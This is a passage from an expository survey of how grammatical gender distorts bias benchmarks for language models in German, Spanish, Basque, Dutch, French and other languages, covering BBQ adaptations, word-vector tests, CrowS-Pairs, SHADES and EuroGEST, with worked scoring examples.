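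Accuracy is the share of correct answers. For ambiguous items, the bias score is

bias = (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all ambiguous items.

Suppose a model gives 60 "unknown", 25 stereotyped and 15 counter-stereotyped answers to 100 ambiguous items. Its accuracy is 0.60 and its bias score is (25 − 15)/100 = 0.10. Only wrong answers can move the score away from zero, so it cannot exceed 1 minus the accuracy, or 0.40 here.

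Jin and colleagues used this version of the score for KoBBQ, the Korean BBQ, and several later adaptations copied it. The original formula, as given in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues, 2025), doubles the stereotyped share of all answers other than "unknown", subtracts 1, and multiplies the result by 1 minus the accuracy. For ambiguous items the result is the same: (2 × 25/40 − 1) × 0.40 = 0.10. For disambiguated items, the KoBBQ score is the accuracy in contexts that fit the stereotype minus the accuracy in contexts that contradict it.

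### The secretary in German

Satheesh, Klug and colleagues (2025), in *GG-BBQ*, translated BBQ's 50 gender-identity templates into German with NLLB-200, an open translation model from Meta, and had a bilingual expert review the output. The model always translated "Who is the secretary?" as *Wer ist die Sekretärin?*, with the feminine noun. A German reader who is told that a man and a woman were late, and is then asked this question, will naturally pick the woman because the noun is feminine. BBQ counts this sensible inference as a wrong and stereotyped answer.

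The expert changed the question to *Wer assistierte dem Vorstand?* ("Who assisted the executive board?"), which doesn't reveal anyone's gender. But the new question is about an activity rather than a job title, and the activity may evoke the stereotype less strongly.

Other errors affected people who weren't among the possible answers. The system turned "reporters" into *Berichterstatter*, the masculine plural, which Satheesh and colleagues replaced with a double form for male and female reporters. In another template, two people console a friend after a break-up. German needs either *Freund* or *Freundin*, so the team wrote a template for each. The friend's gender changes the scene, although it doesn't give away the answer. Adjectives also needed endings that matched each person's gender, as in *freundliche Frau* and *freundlicher Mann* ("friendly woman", "friendly man").

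The 50 templates grew to 167, mostly to accommodate gendered words, and the corrections took more than 15 hours. Satheesh and colleagues concluded that the machine translation was useless for estimating gender bias without manual review.

A single faulty template can matter a lot if a study uses only part of BBQ. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) translated BBQ into five languages with DeepL and tested GPT-4 on the first 100 items in each of five categories. The gender-identity category has more than 5,600 items from 50 templates, or about 113 per template. If the items are in template order, the first 100 could all come from one or two templates, and one wrong noun could affect most of the gender score.

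### What a given-away answer does to the score

A model with no stereotypes would answer "unknown" to all 100 ambiguous English items in a test, for an accuracy of 1.00 and a bias score of 0. If the grammar of a German translation revealed the stereotyped answer in 20 of those items, as *Sekretärin* does, the model would choose that answer in those 20 and "unknown" in the other 80. Its bias score would rise to (20 − 0)/100 = 0.20, and its accuracy would fall to 0.80. This is the highest bias score possible at that accuracy, so the model would appear to follow the stereotype every time it makes a mistake.

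A false score of 0.20 is larger than any real score Gnadt and colleagues found on ambiguous questions when they tested eight models on their own German version of BBQ. Those scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.14.

Disambiguated items can have the same problem. If the context states that the man is the secretary and the question asks for *die Sekretärin*, the item contradicts itself. If this happens in 10 of 50 contexts that go against the stereotype, and the model's answer follows the noun rather than the context, the model gets 40 of those 50 right (0.80). It gets all 50 of the contexts that fit the stereotype right (1.00), because the feminine noun agrees with the facts there. The difference is again 0.20.

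Whether the errors cancel depends on how the translation system chooses gender. If the board-meeting template paired the secretary question with "Who is the chair?", a system that always uses the masculine would produce *der Sekretär* and *der Vorsitzende*. A tested model that took both to mean the man would give one counter-stereotyped answer and one stereotyped answer, so its accuracy would fall but its bias score would stay at 0. A system that follows job stereotypes would produce *die Sekretärin* and *der Vorsitzende*, and if the model followed those genders, both errors would raise the bias score. BBQ's paired questions therefore offer some protection against a uniform masculine default, but none against stereotyped translation. Even the protection against a masculine default is imperfect, because masculine nouns can be generic and a model may follow them less consistently than feminine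 ones.

### Another German BBQ from the same templates

Gnadt and colleagues built GerBBQ+ from the same category of BBQ, but they dropped 27 of the 50 English templates and added six new ones, leaving 29 compared with 167 in GG-BBQ. They dropped 13 templates because gendered wording was hard to avoid in German and 14 because they concerned other biases. Dropping a template removes the risk that its grammar gives away an answer, but it may leave the test with fewer questions about jobs, where German nouns most often show gender.

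Claude 3 Haiku had a substantially higher bias score in ambiguous contexts on the German test GerBBQ+ than in the English BBQ results that Anthropic had published. GerBBQ+ lacks more than half of the English gender templates and includes six that have no English original, so the comparison reflects a change of questions, though the model may well also be more biased in German.

The wording of an item can matter even within German. GG-BBQ has one set of items about "a man" and "a woman" and another with first names, some of them unisex. In ambiguous contexts, all ten models that Satheesh and colleagues tested had positive bias scores on the first set and negative scores on the second. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, went from 0.43 to −0.41. On the set with names, six of the ten models came within 0.01 of the most negative score their accuracy allowed, so nearly all their wrong answers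 went against the stereotype. Because the models are so different, such a uniform result looks more like an effect of how the items were built or labelled than of social attitudes, though Satheesh and colleagues leave the cause open.

The instructions around the items also involve a choice between formal and familiar address, which English doesn't have. Satheesh and colleagues tried five German prompts, four of which address the model formally, as in *Wählen Sie die richtige Antwort* ("Choose the right answer"). The fifth uses the familiar *Wähl* and otherwise matches one of the formal prompts word for word. Comparing those two would have isolated the effect of formality, but the team reported results for only one prompt, a different formal one.

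### Neutral wording first in Spanish and Catalan

For *ESBBQ and CABBQ*, Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues (2025) had a translation graduate adapt BBQ to Spanish by hand, with two reviewers. A professional translator then produced the Catalan version from the Spanish. Each version has 323 templates and 27,320 items. The team published explicit rules for gender that depend on what the English template contains.

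If everyone in a template had the same stated gender, the team kept it in translation. If a template about something other than gender contrasted a man with a woman, the team split it into two versions, one with two men and one with two women. For example, a hypothetical item about age might describe a grandfather and his granddaughter trying to book a taxi with a phone app. A model that picks the grandfather as the one who struggled may be stereotyping old people, or it may tend to pick men. With a grandfather and a grandson, gender can't explain the choice. The Spanish version therefore removes a confound present in the English original.

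If the English leaves gender open, the translators first try to keep it open, either by using *persona* ("person"), which is grammatically feminine whatever the person's gender, or by rewording the sentence. A literal Spanish translation of "Who is bad at math?" would be *¿Quién es malo en matemáticas?*, with a masculine adjective. EsBBQ instead uses *¿Quién tiene problemas con las matemáticas?* ("Who has problems with mathematics?"), in which no word depends on the person's gender. The translators write separate masculine and feminine versions only when neither method works. They treat other people in the text the same way, so a bystander whose gender Spanish has to show is a man in some items and a woman in others.

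The feminine Spanish noun *persona* may be less neutral than it seems. Gnadt and colleagues asked eight models in German to write about a fictional *Person*, a feminine noun, or *Mensch* ("human being"), a masculine one. Both words can refer to anyone. With three of the models, the character's gender matched the noun's grammatical gender in roughly 80% of texts. The lowest figure was 53%, for Claude 3 Haiku, which made 93% of its characters female. The experiment used only six prompts, and its results may not carry over to Spanish. Both people in a BBQ item are usually *personas*, so the noun can't favour one answer over the other, though it could still make the whole scene seem to be about women.

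Where English has "a", Spanish uses *un* or *una* depending on the noun's gender, so a template with a fixed article before the slot would be ungrammatical for half the words. Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues therefore stored each word together with its article.

EsBBQ and CaBBQ also include every combination of the words that can fill a template's slots. The program that generates BBQ instead draws some words at random, including surnames, the wording of "unknown" and words that vary the scene. Random choices cancel out over a long test, but a single template may produce only a dozen items. If each of 12 items had an equal chance of a male or female bystander, the split would be 9 to 3 or more uneven about 15% of the time. To keep the number of items manageable, the team shortened the word lists, for instance to two first names per gender, and dropped surnames. It kept the slots for extra words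 mainly where they were needed to represent both genders.

Every model the team tested had a positive average bias score in both languages, and the Spanish and Catalan results followed very similar patterns. Comparing these two versions with each other is safer than comparing either with English, because their items are parallel and both languages mark gender in largely the same places. The questions changed between English and Spanish. Of 234 English templates, the team kept 145 with the same target groups, changed the groups in 68 and removed 21 that didn't fit Spanish society. It also wrote 110 new ones. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which adapts the gender and sexual-orientation templates for the Philippines, also sorts them into templates to remove, translate or modify. Both projects sort templates by culture, so they can keep one whose stereotype exists locally even if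 its grammar gives away the answer.

### Writing out every variant

Meta researchers took a different approach with Massive Multilingual HolisticBias (MMHB). It derives from HolisticBias, a set of about 472,000 English sentences used to prompt language models and test translation systems. Each sentence combines a pattern such as "I love being a …" with a description and a noun, as in "I love being a working-class friend". *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Tan, Hansanti et al., 2025) describes the method for producing all the variants of each sentence.

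Translating hundreds of thousands of sentences individually would have cost too much, so linguists translated the patterns, descriptions and nouns separately. Every slot and word has a tag for gender, case or formality, number, and type of element. The Spanish for "deaf" has four entries, *sordo*, *sorda*, *sordos* and *sordas*. A program then joins the parts whose tags match. For "I love being a working-class friend" it produces *Amo ser un amigo trabajador* and *Amo ser una amiga trabajadora*, plus both sentences with the optional *yo* ("I") in front.

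The second part of the tag records case or formality where a language needs it and is otherwise marked unspecified. If a language has several words for "I" or "you", the supervising linguist adds a separate version of the pattern for each, so the number of variants depends on much more than gender. In the part of MMHB that covers all eight languages, an English sentence has an average of 1.4 French versions, 6.8 Spanish and 13.7 Vietnamese, although the Vietnamese words in these patterns don't change for gender.

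MMHB and EsBBQ have conflicting rules on rewording. "I have friends who are …" could become *Tengo amistades que son …*, literally "I have friendships that are …", which leaves the friends' gender open. Tan and colleagues reject this because "friend" and "friendship" aren't the same word, and require both *amigos* and *amigas*. Rewording works better for BBQ, where the correct answer depends on the question staying ambiguous. Asking for *der Sekretär* in one version and *die Sekretärin* in another would balance the bias score, but neither version would fairly test whether the model can say "unknown". For a sentence such as "I love being a disabled veteran", writing both a masculine and a feminine version works better because it keeps the meaning closer to the English and allows a direct comparison.

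MMHB also provides new evidence of the male default. Tan and colleagues had NLLB-200 translate English sentences into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, then compared the output with masculine and feminine reference translations. They used chrF, which scores two texts from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters they share. The output scored an average of 12.24 points higher against the masculine references, although the English was identical for both, as in the FairTranslate study. The gap was widest for descriptions of religion, at 15.30 points. When the model translated into English, sentences with masculine forms scored 3.88 points higher than the same sentences with feminine forms.

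About a third of MMHB's 28 patterns describe the speaker, as in "I used to be a …" or "As a …, I have an opinion about that". The result therefore suggests that the male default applies to "I" as well as to third parties, although the average combines sentences about the speaker with sentences about others.

*Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023), an earlier and much smaller version, shows how a test can confuse grammatical gender with referential gender. It combined three patterns with 118 descriptions in 50 languages, and also found better translations for masculine forms. The gap was more than 8 points when translating from English and almost 4 points, on a different scale, when translating into English. The test included sentences such as "I am a wealthy person", which is *Soy una persona rica* in Spanish whoever is speaking. The scoring treated this as a feminine translation, so a system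 that produced the only natural Spanish sentence appeared to favour women. Tan and colleagues corrected this by testing gender bias only on English sentences that have both a masculine and a feminine translation.

MMHB's method suits some languages better than others. In German, adjective endings depend on the article as well as on gender and case, and Tan and colleagues say the program that joins the parts would need adjusting.

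### Basque, Dutch and Turkish

Basque has no grammatical gender, so most of these difficulties do not arise. Zulaika and Saralegi (2025) built *BasqBBQ* by translating BBQ with a neural system and having native speakers correct the output. Their main grammatical problem was case, which Basque marks with endings on nouns. They added four columns to the templates for the endings that each name or group needs.

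Gender caused trouble in one place, because Basque uses the same word, *biloba*, for "grandson" and "granddaughter". Some English items therefore became duplicates, and the directly translated age category has 3,600 items instead of 3,680. This loss of about 2% in one category is small compared with the German team's 117 extra templates.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) translated BBQ into Dutch, Spanish and Turkish to create *MBBQ*. Of these three languages, only Spanish marks gender on most adjectives and nouns for people. To separate language from culture, they kept only stereotypes that native speakers recognised in all four languages, including English, which left 98 of the 325 templates. Native speakers then saw two machine translations of each template and chose the better one or wrote their own.

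The team also built a control set to check whether a model can do the task in a given language. It replaces the two people in each item with two first names of the same gender, so that no stereotype distinguishes them. If a model does equally well on the control set in Spanish and English, weaker language skills are unlikely to explain a difference in bias. However, the control set can't be used to detect questions whose grammar gives away the answer. A feminine noun in the question identifies the woman if the other person is a man, but not if both people are women.

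Across seven models, where bias differed significantly between languages, it was generally highest in Spanish and lowest in English or Turkish. This is weak evidence that gender marking raised the scores, although it is the order we would expect if it had. The native speakers may have caught the faulty questions, and the gender-identity category makes up only 528 of MBBQ's 10,072 items, or about 5%. The models may also have learned more stereotypes from Spanish text or had more safety training in English.

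### Scores before and after correction

These records show that translation errors occur and that some of them reveal the answer, but they provide much less evidence of how much the errors change real models' scores. Measuring that would require running the same model on both the flawed and the corrected translation, which few teams have done. Satheesh and colleagues had both versions of the German templates but scored their ten models only on the corrected one. The 0.20 in the example above is therefore what a model would score if it always followed the grammar, and a real model might follow it less often.

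The nearest comparison comes from Zulaika and Saralegi, who ran Llama-eus-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque, on two Basque tests. One is a direct translation of BBQ that keeps its American stereotypes, and the other is BasqBBQ, which replaces them with local ones. Both are grammatically sound, so the comparison shows the effect of cultural adaptation, not grammar. The table gives bias scores in ambiguous contexts as percentages. Zulaika and Saralegi use negative numbers for stereotyped answers, but the table uses positive numbers to match the other BBQ versions.

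| Category | Direct translation | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 26.5 | 12.9 |
| Disability | 20.9 | 10.5 |
| Age | 13.9 | 8.1 |
| Gender identity | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Race and ethnicity | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Average of all categories | 11.5 | 8.6 |

Adaptation lowered the overall score by about 3 points and halved it for physical appearance and disability. The direct translation also includes a religion category that BasqBBQ lacks, but leaving it out hardly changes the average. In English, however, the adapted version produced a higher score, with the original Llama-3.1-8B averaging 17.5 on an English translation of BasqBBQ and 15.1 on the English BBQ.

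The gender-identity score rose from 4.5 on the direct translation to 7.1 on the adapted version, but when the model picked a person, its preference for the stereotyped answer was about the same in both. The score rose because the model answered "unknown" much less often on the adapted version, which lowered its accuracy on these ambiguous items from 0.61 to 0.30 and gave it more chances to give a stereotyped answer. Dividing each score by the percentage of wrong answers adjusts for this and gives 4.5/39, or about 12%, for the direct translation and 7.1/70, or about 10%, for the adapted version.

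## Bias scores computed from word and sentence probabilities

BBQ scores the answers a model gives. Many other bias tests check whether the vectors that represent words, or the probabilities of whole sentences, follow a stereotype. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes earlier research showing that such tests can pick up associations in models that seem unbiased when asked directly. But gender agreement changes the vectors and probabilities themselves, so it can distort the score even when no wording reveals the answer.

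### Word vectors in gendered languages

A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a program assigns to a word based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. To measure gender bias, researchers subtract the vector for "she" from the vector for "he", which gives a gender direction. They multiply a word's vector by that direction, number by number, and add up the results. The word leans towards "he" if the total is positive and towards "she" if it is negative. English "nurse" leans towards "she", which researchers count as bias because English grammar doesn't connect nurses with women.

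Every Italian noun is grammatically masculine or feminine. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, used the Italian words for "he" and "she", *lui* and *lei*, to build the gender direction. The masculine noun *secolo* ("century") scored 0.073 and the feminine *zuppa* ("soup") −0.079. The score for *zuppa* probably reflects grammatical agreement rather than a stereotype, since the word appears next to the same feminine articles and adjectives as words for women. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) reports that this grammatical effect is larger than the bias researchers want to measure, and that replacing the words in the training text with their dictionary forms may weaken both.

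In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the gender of people from grammatical gender in Spanish and French by estimating a direction for each. For the gender of people, they took pairs such as *hombre* ("man") and *mujer* ("woman") and found the main direction in which the pairs differ, d_PCA. For grammatical gender, they took about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine common nouns, most of which have no counterpart in the other gender, and found the direction that best separates the two groups, d_g. The grammatical gender direction predicted a noun's gender with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.

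The two directions overlapped, with a similarity of 0.389 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Some overlap is unavoidable because *mujer* both refers to a woman and takes feminine agreement. Zhou and colleagues removed it by subtraction:

d_s = d_PCA − (d_PCA · d_g) d_g.

The product in brackets is the amount of grammatical gender in the original direction. Subtracting it leaves a semantic direction, d_s, perpendicular to the grammatical one. Most Spanish nouns for things, such as the words for "map" and "spoon", are close to zero on d_s, as they should be.

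Words for jobs still fall on opposite sides, and rightly so, because *enfermera* means a female nurse and *enfermero* a male one. For these words, Zhou and colleagues therefore ask whether the two forms are equally far from neutral. Let s be a word's average similarity to words for men minus its average similarity to words for women. The bias of a job is then

b = | |s(masculine form)| − |s(feminine form)| |.

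With invented numbers, if the masculine form of "doctor" scored 0.20 and the feminine form −0.30, the bias would be 0.10. In the Spanish vectors, feminine job titles leaned further towards women than masculine titles did towards men. When the team aligned Spanish vectors with English ones, "lawyer" was closer to the masculine *abogado* than to the feminine *abogada*.

Zhou and colleagues treat this imbalance as bias, but the masculine default could cause part of it. *Abogado* can also refer to a lawyer of any gender, so even in a society with no stereotypes about lawyers, it would appear in less clearly male contexts and be a closer match for "lawyer". Subtracting a direction learned mostly from nouns for things does not correct for this.

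Newer models give a word a different vector in each sentence. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) addresses the same separation of grammatical gender from meaning in these models, and argues that credible bias measurement in gendered languages depends on it. It also points to a dispute in psychology over whether grammatical gender influences how people think about and describe objects. If it does, subtracting grammatical gender also removes some meaning.

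### Job titles in German and Dutch

BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018, learns by filling in hidden words. This allows a more direct test than comparing vectors. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, hid the first word of sentences like "He is a kindergarten teacher" and recorded the probability BERT gave to "he". They then hid the job as well and recorded the probability again. The association between the person and the job is

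association = ln(probability with the job visible / probability with the job hidden).

A positive value means that the word for the person is more likely when the job is visible. The team chose 20 jobs held mostly by men in the United States, 20 held mostly by women and 20 with an even split. They combined these with 18 words for people and five sentence patterns to make 5,400 sentences in English and 5,400 in German. The table shows the average associations.

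| Jobs held by | English, words for women | English, words for men | German, words for women | German, words for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |
| Both equally | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| Mostly women | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |

The English results matched the gender split in the labour market. Showing the model a job held mostly by men made words for women less than half as likely, on average. In German, the type of job hardly mattered. Any job made words for women about eight times as likely and words for men about four times as likely.

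The German sentences used a feminine job title for every woman and a masculine one for every man. In *Meine Mutter, die Feuerwehrfrau, hatte einen guten Arbeitstag* ("My mother, the firefighter, had a good day at work"), hiding *Mutter* leaves *Feuerwehrfrau*, which can only refer to a woman. BERT could therefore predict the person's gender from the form of the job title, without any stereotype about firefighters. Bartl and colleagues conclude that the method suits English but not German. The higher values for women fit the use of masculine titles as the default in German, which makes a feminine title stronger evidence of gender than a masculine one. The form of the job title may have been so informative that a stereotype had little further effect, so the flat results don't show that the German model had no stereotypes.

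Dutch lets researchers compare marked and unmarked job titles for the same woman. A female director can be called a *directrice* or a *directeur*, which was historically the masculine form and is now also generic. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books and found a direction separating words for men from words for women. They then checked which side a job title fell on in sentences such as *De vrouw is een directeur* ("The woman is a director").

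These sentences all had a subject that identified the person as a woman. For jobs held mostly by men, the model's representation of the job title fell on the female side 83% of the time if the title had a feminine suffix and 9% of the time if it didn't. For jobs held mostly by women, the figures were 97% and 60%. The representation depended far more on the suffix than on the subject.

A translator could justify either Dutch word for "director" in "The woman is a director", and the choice could greatly change the result of a vector-based test. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because Klein and colleagues studied a small model and measured its internal representations, not its output. They also warn that the suffix may not be the only cause, because suffixes and stereotypes are hard to separate in the training text.

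The subtraction method of Zhou and colleagues can't separate grammatical gender from stereotype in Dutch, because it estimates a purely grammatical direction from masculine and feminine nouns for things, and Dutch doesn't systematically divide those nouns by gender in this way. Klein and colleagues suggest inventing job titles instead, such as *blorateur* and *bloratrice*, which differ in their suffix but can't have acquired a stereotype.

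### How translation breaks sentence pairs

Other tests compare whole sentences using minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, such as "Women are nice" and "Men are nice". *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known collection and has 1,508 English pairs covering nine types of bias. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so a model with no overall preference scores 50.

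Translation can erase the difference between the two sentences in a pair. "He was timid" and "She was timid" both become *Hän oli arka* in Finnish. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) translated 362 English test items into seven languages with Google Translate and discarded 37 translations because the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped versions had become identical. Fourteen were in Swahili, 13 in Spanish and five in Hindi. Spanish has separate words for "he" and "she", but speakers usually leave out subject pronouns.

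Pairs whose two sentences become identical in translation lower the score if they stay in the test. Suppose a model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in 60 of 100 English pairs, and translation makes 20 of the pairs identical. If the rate is still 60% in the other 80 pairs, the stereotyped sentence has the higher probability in 48 of them. Identical sentences have equal probability, so the other 20 pairs never count as stereotyped, and the score falls from 60 to 48. Because 48 is below 50, the model appears slightly biased against stereotypes, even though its rate in the pairs that still differ is 60%.

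In gendered languages, the two sentences can instead differ in too many words. Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025), in *SHADES*, give the French example *Les femmes sont gentilles* ("Women are nice"). Replacing *femmes* with *hommes* ("men") also changes the adjective to *gentils*, so both sentences are correct French but differ in two words.

Gender agreement causes problems for the CrowS-Pairs scoring method. The method scores only the words that both sentences share, given the words that differ, so that a sentence does not score higher just because it contains a common word. In the English pair, the shared words are "are nice". In the French pair, they are *les* and *sont* ("the" and "are"). The adjective expresses the stereotype, but it largely drops out of the French score because its form differs between the two sentences (*gentilles* and *gentils*). Part of it may remain if the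 model splits these forms into pieces and one piece is the same in both.

Other tests score the adjective itself, and their results can depend on how the model divides it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A feminine form may need more tokens than the masculine one. For example, a model might treat *gentils* as one token with a probability of 1%, but split *gentilles* into two, the first with a probability of 1% and the second with 90%, because the ending is easy to guess after *femmes*. The whole word *gentilles* then has a probability of 0.9%, almost the same as the masculine form. But many tests average over tokens to avoid penalising long words. The geometric mean for *gentilles* is about 9.5%, compared with 1% for *gentils*, so the model would seem to associate niceness strongly with women purely because of how it divides the word.

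### CrowS-Pairs and SHADES in other languages

As Klein and colleagues recount, Névéol and colleagues made a French version of CrowS-Pairs in 2022 and added stereotypes specific to France, which a translation from English would have missed. Fort and colleagues then translated the pairs into seven more languages. They found that some stereotypes couldn't be translated, and that minimal pairs are hard to construct in languages with grammatical gender and many word endings.

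Dutch poses less of a problem, because an adjective after "are" doesn't change with the noun. For *Dutch CrowS-Pairs*, Strazda and Spanakis (2025) translated the English pairs with Google Translate and had two native speakers review the results. They dropped 45 pairs, which left 1,463. Many of the changes they describe fixed faults in the English. One original pair contrasts "Men are hunters" with "Women are not hunters", which changes both the group and the claim. The Dutch version has *Mannen zijn jagers* and *Vrouwen zijn jagers*, so only the group differs. Another pair contrasted poor people with white people, and the translators changed "white" to "rich".

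They compared two Dutch, two French and two English models, each on a version of the test in its own language:

| Model | Language | All pairs | Gender pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTje | Dutch | 54.8 | 51.5 |
| RobBERT | Dutch | 54.8 | 53.4 |
| FlauBERT | French | 55.0 | 48.3 |
| CamemBERT | French | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| BERT | English | 61.5 | 60.2 |
| RoBERTa | English | 65.1 | 57.5 |

Strazda and Spanakis conclude that the English models are the most biased and the Dutch ones the least. But the models, their training text and the test sentences all change with the language, so the table can't show which of them is responsible for the difference in scores. The two French models differ by almost 11 points on the same gender pairs, so French grammar alone doesn't determine the score.

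A faulty pair affects the score more in a small translated sample. *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) used three samples of 40 pairs in each language to avoid translating the whole collection. One faulty pair can change the score of a 40-pair sample by 2.5 points.

SHADES began with stereotypes from many countries instead of a finished English test. Its 43 native and fluent speakers collected 304 stereotypes and expressed them in 16 languages. They considered using sentence templates with a slot for the group, but changing the group often meant changing other words. Describing those changes required more grammatical training than some contributors had, so they wrote out 443 contrasting statements in full, and a smaller team with linguistic expertise made the templates afterwards.

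Writing the contrasts by hand ensures that the sentences are grammatical, but it doesn't solve the scoring problem, because *gentilles* and *gentils* still differ in length and frequency. All the stereotypes were also translated into the other languages through English, so details of gender or politeness in a Hindi original could have been lost, although the contributors discussed difficult translations as a group.

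### Politeness differences within a pair

The two sentences in a translated pair can also differ in formality. Kumar had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether each of the 2,497 remaining translations preserved the contrast in the English item and changed nothing else. It rated 69% as fully preserving the contrast. Korean had the lowest share, 55%, mostly because the two sentences in a pair used different politeness levels. If the stereotyped sentence ends in a casual form and the other in a polite one, a model that assigns higher probability to casual Korean will appear to prefer the stereotype.

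Such errors could explain why scores differ between languages, and Kumar's results allow a partial check. Kumar tested ten open models on a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference. The English average was 0.536, and every model scored lower in every other language. The average drop was 0.033 for imperfect translations and 0.018 for fully preserved ones, so translation faults accounted for only part of the drop. For Korean, the drop was about as large on the fully preserved items, but there were only 197 of these, too few to be confident that it was real. The judge was a language model rather than a native speaker, so it may have missed subtler changes.

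A lower average score doesn't necessarily mean less bias. Kumar compared each item's English score with its score after rewording in English and after translation. The correlation was 0.48 for rewording and 0.23 for translation. In other languages the models still had clear preferences, but on different items, and these preferences partly cancelled out in the average. We can't tell from Kumar's data whether the models have different stereotypes in each language or the translations differ in meaning from the originals.

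### EuroGEST, step by step

Gender agreement is a nuisance in most of these tests, but GEST, the stereotype test by Pikuliak and colleagues, and its extension EuroGEST use it to measure stereotyping. GEST covers English and nine Slavic languages and has sentences for 16 stereotypes, such as "women are beautiful" and "men are leaders", which the team defined with the help of gender experts. EuroGEST brings the total to 30 languages. That breadth is unusual. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* cites a survey by Gamboa and colleagues as finding that bias evaluation remains concentrated on a limited set of languages.

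The sentences are in the first person, so in many languages their grammar shows the speaker's gender. To get both versions, Rowe and colleagues put each English sentence inside a wrapper, "The man said" or "The woman said", before translating it. The wrapper specifies the speaker's gender, so the translation system doesn't have to guess and default to the masculine. If both wrappers produce the same sentence, the translation doesn't reveal the speaker's gender. A spelling filter then helps separate pairs that differ only in gender marking from pairs in which the system also changed a word.

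The test next compares the likelihoods a model assigns to the two versions. For each stereotype, this gives a masculine rate, q, which is above 0.5 if the model favours the masculine versions and below 0.5 if it favours the feminine ones. The formula in the June 2025 version of the paper subtracts the masculine likelihood from the feminine one, which conflicts with the paper's definition. This is probably a misprint, but anyone reimplementing the test from the formula should check the sign, because the wrong sign would swap the two genders.

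The overall score compares stereotypes about men with stereotypes about women:

g = q(masculine stereotypes) / q(feminine stereotypes).

Suppose a model has a masculine rate of 0.75 for sentences like "I am a natural leader" and 0.65 for sentences like "I am emotional". Then g = 0.75/0.65 = 1.15, so the model favours masculine wording more strongly for the statements stereotypically associated with men. If we only compared each rate with 0.5, we would label both sets masculine-biased and miss the difference between them.

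The ratio removes a preference for masculine forms if that preference multiplies both sets' rates by the same factor. If another model had rates of 0.60 and 0.52, both a fifth lower, g would still be 1.15. But a masculine default needn't work that way, because a rate can't go above 1. If a third model had three times the first model's odds of choosing the masculine version of every sentence, an average rate of 0.75 would rise to about 0.90 and one of 0.65 to about 0.85. g would then fall to 1.06, even though the stereotype was as strong as before. Comparing g between languages is therefore risky if their masculine defaults differ in strength.

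Differences in token count can also remain after the division. Much of their effect cancels if feminine endings add a token equally often in both sets, but not if the adjectives for "emotional" and "gentle" split into tokens differently from those for "strong" and "rational". How a model splits words varies by language.

Rowe and colleagues tested 24 models. The strongest stereotypes were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong and professional. The same stereotypes recur across languages with different endings, so token counts are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Pikuliak and colleagues had earlier found stereotyping in almost all the models they tested, usually more in larger ones.

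### Adding the opposite statement

Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, object to measuring a stereotype with a single pair of sentences, as SHADES and EuroGEST do. In their example, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B gives "good at math" a score 0.33 lower after "Boys are" than after "Girls are", which suggests that it associates mathematical ability with girls. But its score for "bad at math" is also lower after "Boys are", by 0.48, which suggests that it associates a lack of ability with girls too.

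Subtracting the second result from the first removes the contradiction: −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15. The model assigns both statements a higher probability when they are about girls, but the difference is smaller for "good at math", so relative to its general tendency to favor girls, it associates ability with boys. Across nine models and four languages, 17% to 30% of the stereotypes from SHADES gave such contradictory results.

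The same subtraction could help with agreement. If a model gives feminine adjectives a lower probability than masculine ones, and the gap is the same for "good" and "bad", the gap cancels. EuroGEST's ratio already does something similar for whole sets of stereotypes, though not for each stereotype. Stepanova and colleagues didn't test subtraction where agreement would matter most, because they excluded stereotypes in which the wording of the attribute depends on the group. On the items they kept, they found almost no statistically significant differences in the strength of gender stereotypes between English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. Stereotypes about people from particular regions did differ, and in many models they were weaker outside English.

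*From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) takes its 12,000 items from Reddit posts originally written in English, Spanish, French and German, and translates only the search terms used to find the posts. No translator therefore had to invent a speaker's gender or a form of address. A format with two blanks prevents grammatical gender from revealing the expected answer. But the posts differ in content between languages, so a gap between the French and English scores can't be attributed to language alone.

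## Experiments that change only the gender marking

To measure the effect of gendered endings alone, researchers write masculine and feminine versions of the same prompt in one language, send both to a model many times and compare the answers. If the answers differ consistently between the two versions, the endings are responsible. Comparing a translated test with its English original can't isolate this effect, because the two differ in many other ways.

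### Degree advice for *indeciso* and *indecisa*

Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Names*, ran this experiment in Italian. In their prompts, a student who can't choose a university degree asks for five suggestions. The masculine version uses *Sono uno studente* ("I am a student") and *Sono indeciso* ("I am undecided"), and the feminine version uses *Sono una studentessa* and *Sono indecisa*. Neither version includes the student's interests or grades.

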